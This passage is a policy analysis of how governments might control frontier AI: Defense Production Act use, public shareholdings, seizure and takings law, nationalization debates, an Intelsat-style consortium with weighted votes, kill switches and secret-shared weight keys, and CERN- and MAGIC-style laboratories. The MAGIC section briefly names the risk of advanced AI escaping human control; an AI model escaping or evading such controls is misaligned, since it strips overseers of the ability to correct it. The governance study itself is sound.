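Politicians and researchers with quite different views dislike this use of the Act. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence so far that the Act has become a general tool for steering the economy.

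### Public stakes in AI companies

A government can also seek influence by buying shares. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. The public would profit if Intel recovered, but officials gained little formal say over what Intel makes.

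In the same year, the government obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese firm, and paid nothing for it. The share gave the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto training runs, which would be far more useful to a government-led project than a tenth of the profits.

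Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. Sanders's proposal is much larger in scale. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion when it listed, so buying even a tenth of it at market prices would cost over $100 billion, more than eleven times the price of the Intel stake. Companies might give the government shares in return for protection or contracts, but a government that wanted half of the industry would probably have to take it by compulsion.

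With half the voting shares, officials could choose or block directors. The directors would still owe duties to the other shareholders, who could sue if the company gave its most valuable model to one owner for nothing. To meet the IAPS test, the government would also need a right to a copy of the model, which it could have obtained by contract without buying shares. Even purely financial stakes have opponents in both parties. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, both oppose the administration's investments.

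### Seizing a company or its model

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he argued would leave the army short of weapons. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president had no power to do this. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and had considered and rejected such a power when it wrote its labour laws in 1947. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government had found its seizure procedure too cumbersome to use.

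Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard guide for later cases. Under it, a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action, less when Congress has said nothing, and the least when he acts against its wishes. An order to seize model weights would fall into the second or third group unless a statute supported it. An old conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers only goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the Energy Department. A general-purpose model would be unlikely to qualify.

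Congress could pass a new law authorizing a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, for any private property it took. That would make a takeover very expensive, and Congress has resisted even the much smaller Genesis budget.

Copying a company's weights might cost the government less than buying the company, but how much less is uncertain. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property and that the government can owe money for disclosing them. The company would still have its own copy, but a secret is valuable because nobody else has it. The company's loss might be modest if the government locked its copy away and sold nothing, but could approach the value of the business if the government gave copies to rival companies.

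*Monsanto* also suggests a way to reduce the compensation the government would owe. The company had submitted some of its data after a law set out how the government would use it. The court ruled that the company had no claim for those uses, because it had accepted the terms in exchange for a licence to sell pesticides. Congress could similarly announce that anyone who wants a licence for very large training runs must deliver a copy of the trained model. The Supreme Court has since read this exception narrowly, and in a 2015 case about raisins it refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit from the state. Courts could take years to settle whether permission to train a frontier model counts as such a benefit.

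Heavy regulation can also count as a taking. In such cases, courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Compute limits or forced sharing of models might lead to takings claims if they destroyed a company's ability to do business, according to *The Nationalization of AI Labs*.

The closest precedent for a lawful takeover is probably the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all material usable in bombs the property of a federal commission. Congress passed it before any private industry existed, but still promised compensation to anyone who already owned such material.

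### The nationalization debate of 2026

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, or at most "$20 and bus fare". He regards this as a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men control a technology that their own senior researchers think might kill everyone. The public can't tell whether those warnings are honest or a way to raise share prices, and he thinks either is a reason to remove the owners. He rejects the model of France, which paid heavily for its nationalizations in the 1980s.

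Ackerman's plan, unlike his moral argument, depends on American law. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which no longer contains a power of requisition. The state can sometimes ban a dangerous activity without compensating the people who profited from it, which would help a government that wanted to shut the companies down. But a government that keeps the models and runs them has taken property for public use and must pay for it. Without a constitutional amendment, Ackerman's programme would need both a new statute and a lot of money.

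Thierer opposes every form of government control, including shareholdings. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that a government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this to reduce innovation and endanger free speech. He would address the risks of AI through generally applicable rules and its profits through broad taxes. His argument is good when applied to products, but much less convincing for theft of model weights or a race between companies, where competition is part of the problem. He also treats a passive 10% stake in Intel and the confiscation of a laboratory as the same mistake, when they may share a premise but carry very different risks.

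Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might have been better for a government to build AGI, but that this seemed unlikely to happen. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the second claim, though the IAPS forecasters also thought a government project less likely than not.

Ackerman can cite the Anthropic dispute as a case of a private company deciding what the armed forces may do with a powerful technology, while his opponents can cite a judge's finding that the government punished a critic. If the state had owned Anthropic, no outside company could have refused to support mass surveillance, and no one would have had standing to bring Anthropic's lawsuit. Ackerman himself objects to the industry's growing ties with the security agencies, and a takeover under current law and leadership would probably strengthen those ties.

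### What a takeover obtains if the researchers leave

A government that seized a frontier company would gain a lot even if every researcher left. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* compares these companies to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and enormous amounts of computing power. Those assets would remain, as would the weights, code and training data, and a small team could keep the existing models running.

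Employees who left a nationalized company would take with them the knowledge of how to make the next model, such as which experiments failed or what to do when a run goes wrong after six weeks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and the board gave way within days. If a government seized a single company, its staff could likewise move to a competitor, and the company's technical lead might go with them. The government could prevent this by taking over all the leading companies at once, but that would multiply the compensation it owed and the number of lawsuits.

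A government that took control of AI companies could then lose researchers to other countries. In one of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia offer top American researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, paid upfront, and hundreds accept. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so the government could not simply order people to stay. Congress can conscript people, and it drafted doctors during the Korean War, but reluctant researchers could work slowly or badly without anyone being able to prove it. High pay and a mission they believed in would probably keep more of them. Security clearance rules might still exclude many foreign researchers.

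How much the loss of staff would matter depends on when the government takes over. In the middle of a project, the staff may be worth more than the model weights. Once a system can do most AI research itself, a government could lose many of the researchers and still make progress, provided it kept enough people who could tell whether the system's work was sound. Waiting until then would make a takeover easier, but the company would have made every training decision up to that point, including any mistakes about safety.

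## The Intelsat model of a US-led multinational consortium

If the United States took over its AI companies, its allies would have no say in what those companies built next. A consortium, in which several governments would own shares in a single project, could give them a say, although the largest shareholder would make most of the decisions. One precedent is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own the first global network of communications satellites.

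### How Intelsat began

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it planned to build a satellite system. Most of the traffic ran between America and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The US government wanted to serve them too, to keep them from turning communist. After Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted a report recommending a moon landing and a global satellite network, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

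The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to build the network together with other countries. COMSAT started on 1 February 1963 with a mandate to build the network "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of its shares and the general public held the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its first share sale raised $200 million.

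The United States avoided negotiating through the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to stall and developing countries to ask for one vote per state. The European governments bargained as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. In August 1964, two years after the Act, the governments opened an interim agreement for signature.

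The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid, and a committee of their representatives governed the system. COMSAT managed the system for all the members and also held the American share, which was the largest.

COMSAT hired other companies to develop the satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) normally required it to seek competing bids and to get the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. When bids were equally good, COMSAT was to spread the work among the member countries in rough proportion to their shares. Members could use the resulting inventions free of charge, but only for Intelsat's own system, and this right did not extend to rockets. Rockets that launched satellites could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States shared the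 commercial technology but not the rocket technology, which had the most military value.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. It reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the agreement's target date.

### Votes under the 1964 agreement

The committee had to try for unanimity, and it usually succeeded. When it failed, a simple majority settled most questions, and the United States held a majority by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points.

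Members' votes matched their quotas, the percentages of the cost that they agreed to pay. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note published by the American Society of International Law, lists them. The United States had 61.0 points, the European members had 30.5 together (8.4 of them British), Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. An important decision therefore needed

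61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 points.

The other members had only 39 points between them, so nothing important could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. The European members could therefore block a proposal by voting together, even if those three supported it, but not if Britain sided with the United States.

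If the committee had not settled certain questions about the early satellites within 60 days, such as a contract or a launch, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. Those three and the United States could then overrule all of Europe, but the proposal would fail if Japan alone changed sides. The drafters are unlikely to have chosen 8.5 by accident.

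Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% of the votes, and each original member's share would shrink in proportion. A share of 60.1% would therefore have fallen to as little as 60.1 × 0.83 ≈ 49.9%, and a share of 61.0% to 50.6%. The 1965 note is thus more likely to be right, and 60.1 may be 61.0 with two digits swapped. The difference matters because a 60.1% share could have fallen below the majority the United States needed to win ordinary votes alone. It would have kept its veto over important decisions in either case, because the threshold moved with its own vote.

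### From interim to permanent rules

The United States got its early dominance in return for a promise to negotiate permanent rules later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans counted on having more bargaining power by then. For the same reason, the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as they could.

The 1964 agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for the permanent arrangements, but it stayed in force until they took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that two thirds of the interim members had to accept the new agreement, and that those members had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. Since the United States held more than half of the quotas, the interim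 rules would have continued for as long as it refused to accept the new agreement.

The United States agreed to replace the original rules on terms that considerably reduced its control. The new rules capped its vote at 40% however much it used the system, and each state had one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Members could also set up separate regional systems more easily.

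Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union's rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. The United States controlled the launchers that its allies needed, and from 1965 a presidential directive barred launching other communications satellites from US territory. As more countries acquired satellites, and later fibre-optic cables, Intelsat had to compete on price. The end of the Cold War removed much of the original US motive for supporting Intelsat. It became a private company in 2001.

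### Forethought's plan for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought proposed an "Intelsat for AGI". *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States run the project day to day and give its allies real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not currently plan to continue the research.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to making advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips. Taiwan could become an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei.

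The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. States "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission, would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would fund successive training runs.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models but would own the results. Members would agree to stop frontier training that competes with the project. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The governments would therefore control the training and acquire the model as a group, so the project would pass both parts of the IAPS test.

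States in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate those states' sovereignty. The project would cut other countries out of AI-related trade. As in 1964, the founders would start with an interim treaty, which they would have to replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline.

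A seat on the board of governors would require more than 1% of the investment, which would exclude most countries. Even India, the most populous country, would have to buy additional equity to qualify for a seat. If every country qualified for the reserved 10%, India would get about 0.9% of the total equity from it. That is slightly more than one sixth of the half allocated by population, plus a tiny equal share.

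### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes. Forethought also wants two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four could block a decision.

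If all equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds threshold. Washington could also seek the votes it lacks from later members. But companies that buy equity would get no votes, and under the draft only members have "influence over the decisions", so non-members in good standing may not have votes either. Excluding these two groups' shares changes the result considerably.

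| Shares that carry votes | US vote | US and other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 10% for states in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for later members | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

In the third case, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes and can pass a major decision without the support of any ally. The same would be true if companies bought only 22 of the 23 percentage points, since 52 of 78 votes is exactly two thirds. This might also be the starting position, because the project would sell those shares in stages and unsold shares would presumably carry no votes.

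Only the founders' rule would then restrain the United States, and that rule appears in Forethought's proposal but not in the accompanying draft treaty. Under the draft, two thirds of the votes are enough for any major decision, including amending the treaty. Whenever the United States has two thirds of the votes, it could rewrite every protection its allies had negotiated.

The omission may be an oversight, as the draft is a plain-language sketch. Either adding the founders' rule or copying the 1964 drafters' approach would fix it. The 1964 drafters set the threshold a fixed margin above the largest member's vote, so the United States needed allied support however the shares changed. If the United States held 67.5% of the votes and the margin were still 12.5 points, a decision would need 80%.

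### Kill switches and divided keys

The United States might use its majority for years, then ignore the voting rules once AGI existed and take control of the data centres on its territory. Forethought therefore wants two safeguards that are not in the draft treaty. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that can shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, with six of the nine parts needed to unlock them.

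A method called secret sharing can split the key that decrypts the weights. A computer picks a random curve

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where K is the key, and gives each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore K. With five points, every possible key remains equally likely. (Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers so that the points reveal nothing.)

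The rule treats all founders alike. Although no major vote could pass without the United States, six of its eight partners could combine their points and unlock the weights without it. The United States would probably demand that its own point always be required.

A harder problem is that the lock protects only stored weights. Chips must use the weights to train or run a model, so somebody who controls the building might copy them from the machines during normal use. Specialised chips that keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor could help, but they would have to withstand a government with unlimited physical access. Forethought says the scheme should go ahead only if it is technically feasible.

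The main question about the kill switches is how many countries must agree to use them. If one is enough, New Zealand could stop the project during a trade dispute. If six are needed, they might not agree before a seizure was complete. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. This would limit the harm one government could do, but a country that seized the data centres could keep working with the remaining chips. It could also disconnect the switches before they were used. The switches would be most useful if tampering with them shut the machines down automatically, and the founders would need to test this long before they had to rely on it.

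### What Washington would gain

The United States did not need its allies' technology in 1964, and they put little pressure on it to share. But it wanted a diplomatic victory, which it could not get by imposing a system on others. It also needed foreign consent to build ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Forethought concludes that a leading country can gain from sharing a project it could technically carry out alone.

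For AGI, cost-sharing is a weaker incentive than it sounds. If a training run costs $1 trillion, as Forethought projects for the end of the decade, the United States would owe about $580 billion and its eight partners together about $170 billion. This is because states in good standing get their 10% without paying, so the owners of the other 90% would presumably cover the full cost, and the United States would owe 52/90 of it. Even with the partners' large contribution, Congress would have to find far more money than it has ever considered for the Genesis Mission, while private companies already spend on a similar scale without asking Congress for funding.

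Talent and chips are better reasons to include other countries. Foreign researchers might refuse to help one country become dominant but agree to work for a group of countries, and some Americans might feel the same way. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that nobody can currently replace. An agreement could give the project priority access to chips and commit members to stop supplying non-members.

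The allies could also put pressure on the United States. Forethought lists withholding chip-making equipment, selling it to China, barring their citizens from American AI projects, closing their markets to American AI, and building a rival project, as Airbus was built to compete with Boeing. At the extreme, it mentions cyberattacks and war. It accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and expected to lose all their power.

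Most of the threats would hurt the countries that made them. ASML would lose important customers, and nearly all the proposed founders depend on the United States for defence. A rival project is not very credible yet either. The seven states behind the European laboratory EFAI are considering contributing an amount of computing time that is small by frontier standards, which would leave them in much the same position as the governments that gave up on a rival satellite system in the 1960s. Forethought replies that the threats need not be very credible, since the plan requires so little. That is true of the voting rules, but a foreign-controlled switch on American data centres would be a large concession.

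ASML's machines give the Netherlands leverage only while the United States needs more of them, and chips already delivered keep working. The allies would therefore do best to negotiate early, but the US government may see no reason to share until AGI looks close. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect a sudden explosion in AI's abilities, but considers it more likely that they will see AI as a technology like electricity.

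The allies' decision is easier. Without a project, they would probably have no formal say in American AGI. A small shareholding and a veto that required four of them to agree would be better, provided the United States couldn't later remove the veto by amendment.

### How AGI differs from satellites

In its 2025 study, Forethought discusses several differences between AGI and communications satellites, one of which makes agreement easier. AGI could be worth so much more that even a small share would be attractive, and a country that gets 2% of an enormous gain has less reason to hold out for 3%.

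Military uses make it harder to agree on an AGI consortium. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications, and the 1973 agreement barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes. Military and civilian uses are difficult to separate in this way when the same model can design drones, find weaknesses in software and answer customer enquiries. Export controls also made it hard for Intelsat's engineers to get technical information from American military programmes, and an AGI project would face such controls throughout.

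Governments also knew more about satellites than they know about AI. American agencies had developed much of the early technology, and states had been regulating telephone and telegraph networks for decades. Private companies now own nearly all the AI chips and employ most of the experts. An AGI consortium would therefore depend heavily on its contractors, and its officials might struggle to judge their work. A company like COMSAT, which had its own engineers who could assess other companies' bids, could partly solve this problem. Forethought's plan has no such company between the governments and the developers.

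The most worrying difference between Intelsat and an AGI project is how the balance of power could shift. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate believable. An AGI project might instead make its largest member much stronger every year, especially if the models speed up research. The United States would then have less reason to accept a cap like the 40% limit of 1973, and its allies would have less power to insist on one. Withholding ground stations would not give them leverage either, because an AGI in an American data centre would not need any.

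Intelsat is good evidence that governments can write a weighted voting agreement in two years and run a difficult technical project under it. It is much weaker evidence that the strongest member would honor the agreement if breaking it could bring lasting dominance, because controlling Intelsat could never have brought that.

### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom prefers to keep AGI companies in private hands and let investors worldwide buy shares. He thinks an Intelsat for AGI would be slower to set up, because companies can use existing corporate law while governments would have to negotiate a treaty. Intelsat took two years to set up, which was quick by diplomatic standards but could be too long for AI. But COMSAT ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, so a national project could also begin first and admit partners later, although the allies would then be joining something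 the United States already controlled.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also proposes building his US-led partnership with allied countries and companies in stages. The second phase would be a pilot project, and in the third the partnership would gradually increase its investment based on the pilot's results. It would absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries only after that. Legislators would need to approve less money at the beginning and would have evidence before they committed more. However, rival projects would continue during the early phases, so the partnership would have no monopoly and would be less able to pause.

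Bostrom also objects that governments would have to fund an Intelsat for AGI, when private investors could supply much of the money. He expects AI companies to dislike the plan, because few would prefer working for the consortium as contractors to running complete projects of their own. COMSAT's contractors gave up much less, because none of them already had a global satellite business. If Congress banned competing training runs, today's AI companies might demand compensation for the value they lost.

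A consortium also would not prevent rivals just by existing. Bostrom cites Intersputnik and the various regional systems as rivals to Intelsat. Forethought's plan tries to prevent rivals through its ban on outside training and its trade penalties, but China could refuse to join and train its own models. The promised monopoly would then cover only the members. The project might still have a large lead, which would give it some room to slow down for safety.

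Bostrom thinks the host government would be less likely to seize a project with private shareholders, because rich and influential people would lose money. Forethought's proposal would let companies and individuals buy non-voting shares, which might provide a little of the same protection.

He accepts that the Intelsat model has advantages. People may find it more fitting for governments to develop AGI together than for a company based in one foreign country to do it. Members might also avoid American taxes on their share of the profits, whereas an American company would pay its taxes mainly to the United States. Governments that expect enormous profits from AGI could find the tax advantage alone worth a year or two of delay.

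### More members and more leaks

A consortium has more people to vet and more buildings to guard than a national project. Bostrom raises this objection mainly against projects that would recruit staff worldwide, perhaps with diplomatic protections. Nine allies are much easier to manage than nearly 200 countries, and five of them already share secret intelligence. But Forethought notes that a group limited to those five would have fewer problems of trust, and each country added for its chips reduces that advantage.

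The danger depends on what the members share. If each of nine countries had a complete copy of the weights and, for illustration, a 20% chance of losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%.

The nine countries could share ownership without each holding a copy. If each had only one part of a key that required six parts, a thief would have to succeed in at least six countries, and the chance of that would be about 0.3%. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all nine countries used the same faulty software.

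The data centres partly offset this advantage. Forethought proposes spreading them across the founding countries so that the United States cannot seize them all. But every site that runs the model needs its weights, so each new site makes theft easier. The founders could reduce this risk by using the foreign sites only for work that doesn't need the most capable model, but the sites that run that model would then all be in the United States, which could seize them.

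Divided keys also don't protect ideas. An engineer who understands a better training method can explain it to a foreign government without taking any files. Intelsat gave its members free use of its inventions, and access to technology was one of the main benefits for the Europeans. An AGI consortium would have to share much less, so its members would be paying for influence and profits more than for knowledge.

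Membership could also reduce the motive for theft. A state that already has access to useful models and a share of the profits has less to gain from spying, and it could lose its good standing if caught. This might be enough to deter many countries, but probably not a government that saw the project as a military threat, and such a government is also likely to have the best spies.

### Restricting only the most dangerous AI

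Intelsat also let the US government choose which technology to develop. AT&T had been working on medium-orbit satellites, which were closer to ready. Officials preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator. Three of them can cover nearly the whole planet, and the ground stations are simpler, which suited developing countries and the armed forces. To get the system it wanted, the government accepted what was probably a slower start.

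Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies this thinking to AI, arguing that a project should not monopolise all frontier training, because a blanket ban would also stop models that help people deal with the risks. The monopoly would cover only training that both exceeds a set amount of compute and aims at dangerous abilities, mainly automating AI research or chip design and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

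AI research tops the list because automating it could speed up progress so suddenly that governments would have little time to respond. Without that acceleration, Forethought thinks most other problems would arrive slowly enough to manage.

Meanwhile, governments would pay for abilities that improve human decisions. Forethought suggests models for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical questions, rapid education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy a model that met a certain standard. Some of these tools would be useful even if a rival had them. The United States and China would both benefit, for example, if each could find a good treaty more easily.

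There are two ways to enforce the limit. Companies could apply for a permit for a large training run, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. Or the law could forbid the dangerous abilities and leave companies to comply. The permit system is safer but stricter. Only a handful of companies can afford these runs, so inspectors could test each model repeatedly during training or work inside the company.

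The draft treaty uses the permit system. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the consortium approved and could verify that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. In the summary of Forethought's plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty's version would be much easier for companies to accept, because they could keep developing and selling large models. It would also weaken the effect of the trade penalties on foreign industries, which could get permission too.

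A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. Forethought argues that the law already punishes financial fraud without listing every form of it, and that companies would have little reason to take the risk when they could earn large profits from other models. But programming is both one of the most valuable uses of AI and a large part of AI research. A company that made its model better at writing ordinary software would probably also make it better at building the next model, without intending to break the rule.

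The limit would also have to hold after training, since customers or thieves could train a permitted model further until it gained a forbidden ability. Forethought recognises this and says the difficulties might prove too great, though it would accept slightly more risk from dangerous abilities in return for much better tools. Narrow systems for forecasting or cancer screening would be fairly easy to permit, but the companies most want to train general-purpose models, which are the difficult case.

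## The CERN model of a jointly run international laboratory

Intelsat's members voted according to their shares and hired companies to build the satellites. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, each member state has one vote, and the laboratory employs its own scientists and engineers. "CERN for AI" has become a popular slogan for very different projects. Some people want a European laboratory that could catch up with American companies. Others want a secret facility with a world monopoly on dangerous AI, and still others want a joint project of countries that have no frontier company of their own.

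### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed the CERN convention in 1953. It set up a governing Council in which each member state has one vote, however much it pays. The annual budget is well over a billion Swiss francs. Members contribute according to national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total.

The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN has only about 2,700 staff. More than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines, and universities and institutes around the world pay most of their salaries.

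CERN took a long time to set up. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, the convention came into force in September 1954, and the first accelerator started in 1957. Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN-like body for AI in July 2024. At CERN's pace, that body would be founded in 2029 and start its first machine in 2032.

European governments pooled their money because accelerators cost too much for any one of them and no company wanted to build one. AI may well be too expensive for a single European state, but companies are already building it.

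### A European laboratory to catch up

The most detailed proposal for a European version is *CERN for AI* (2024), by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposed that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, rather than copy American companies, which have more experience and years of secret research to draw on. It would also train large models, partly for the income and partly to learn how.

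Their cost estimate, in billions of euros, is

13 (chips) + 5 (networking) + 6.5 (buildings and cooling) + 4.5 (staff) + 1.5 (electricity) + 1 (other) = 31.5.

This budget would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which contain two AI chips each, and pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The annual cost would be roughly seven times CERN's. Juijn and colleagues meant the laboratory to be competitive by 2026, but its data centres would have only about half the power capacity of the largest private one in September of that year.

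The researchers would work in one attractive city, and the chips would go to one to five sites with plenty of clean power. Juijn and colleagues oppose giving every member a share of the hardware, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data and distance slows them down. They blame political compromise for spreading earlier European funding too thinly. In one programme, 16 states shared less than €100 million to train language models.

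A follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), would give each member state one representative on the board but weight the votes partly by investment, whereas CERN's members have equal votes. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote. If the laboratory built an AGI, its member governments would control both the training and the model, so the project would pass the IAPS test for the group.

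Petropoulos and colleagues also reject CERN's legal form, partly because treaty organisations take years to set up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for public-private research that can set its own salaries. They do want to borrow CERN's long-term funding, since the convention didn't let founders withdraw for the first seven years. AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would need a second large payment soon after the first.

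### MAGIC, a closed world laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) starts from the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs from anyone else, and member states would track AI chips and block exports to countries that stayed out.

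They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore could get through it in roughly eight hours. The limit would therefore stop a great many ordinary commercial models as well as the frontier, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower it as better algorithms make compute go further. (Forethought's draft treaty sets its threshold a thousand times higher.)

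MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which MAGIC could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

The site would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. They couldn't take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They hope those two countries would lead the project, which every nation could join. *Taking control* (2023), a later paper on the same idea, proposes recruiting researchers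 from around the world.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. MAGIC's four defining principles (exclusivity, safety, security and collective support) also don't specify how members would vote or divide the costs, which is a serious gap for a world monopoly on AGI. Under CERN's voting rule, a majority of small states could overrule both superpowers, which would then be unlikely to join. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, the two superpowers could control the project together. Forethought concludes that a global project under the United Nations would be more legitimate than its own plan and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

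### A coalition of middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a "middle power" in AI as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models there. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls such countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they build frontier models together.

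They argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependence and weakness. If they buy American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy their data, withhold its best models or cut off access. If they refuse to buy, they fall behind economically and militarily. Freely downloadable models only partly solve this problem, because licences may forbid military use and security agencies may block the release of the most capable models. The US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which makes this worry look reasonable.

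Abecassis and colleagues point out that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. A group of countries can therefore share that cost and each pay for its own use. The difficulty is that the other G7 countries would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, by the researchers' count, they together had AI computing equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7% of the United States' 1,079,000.

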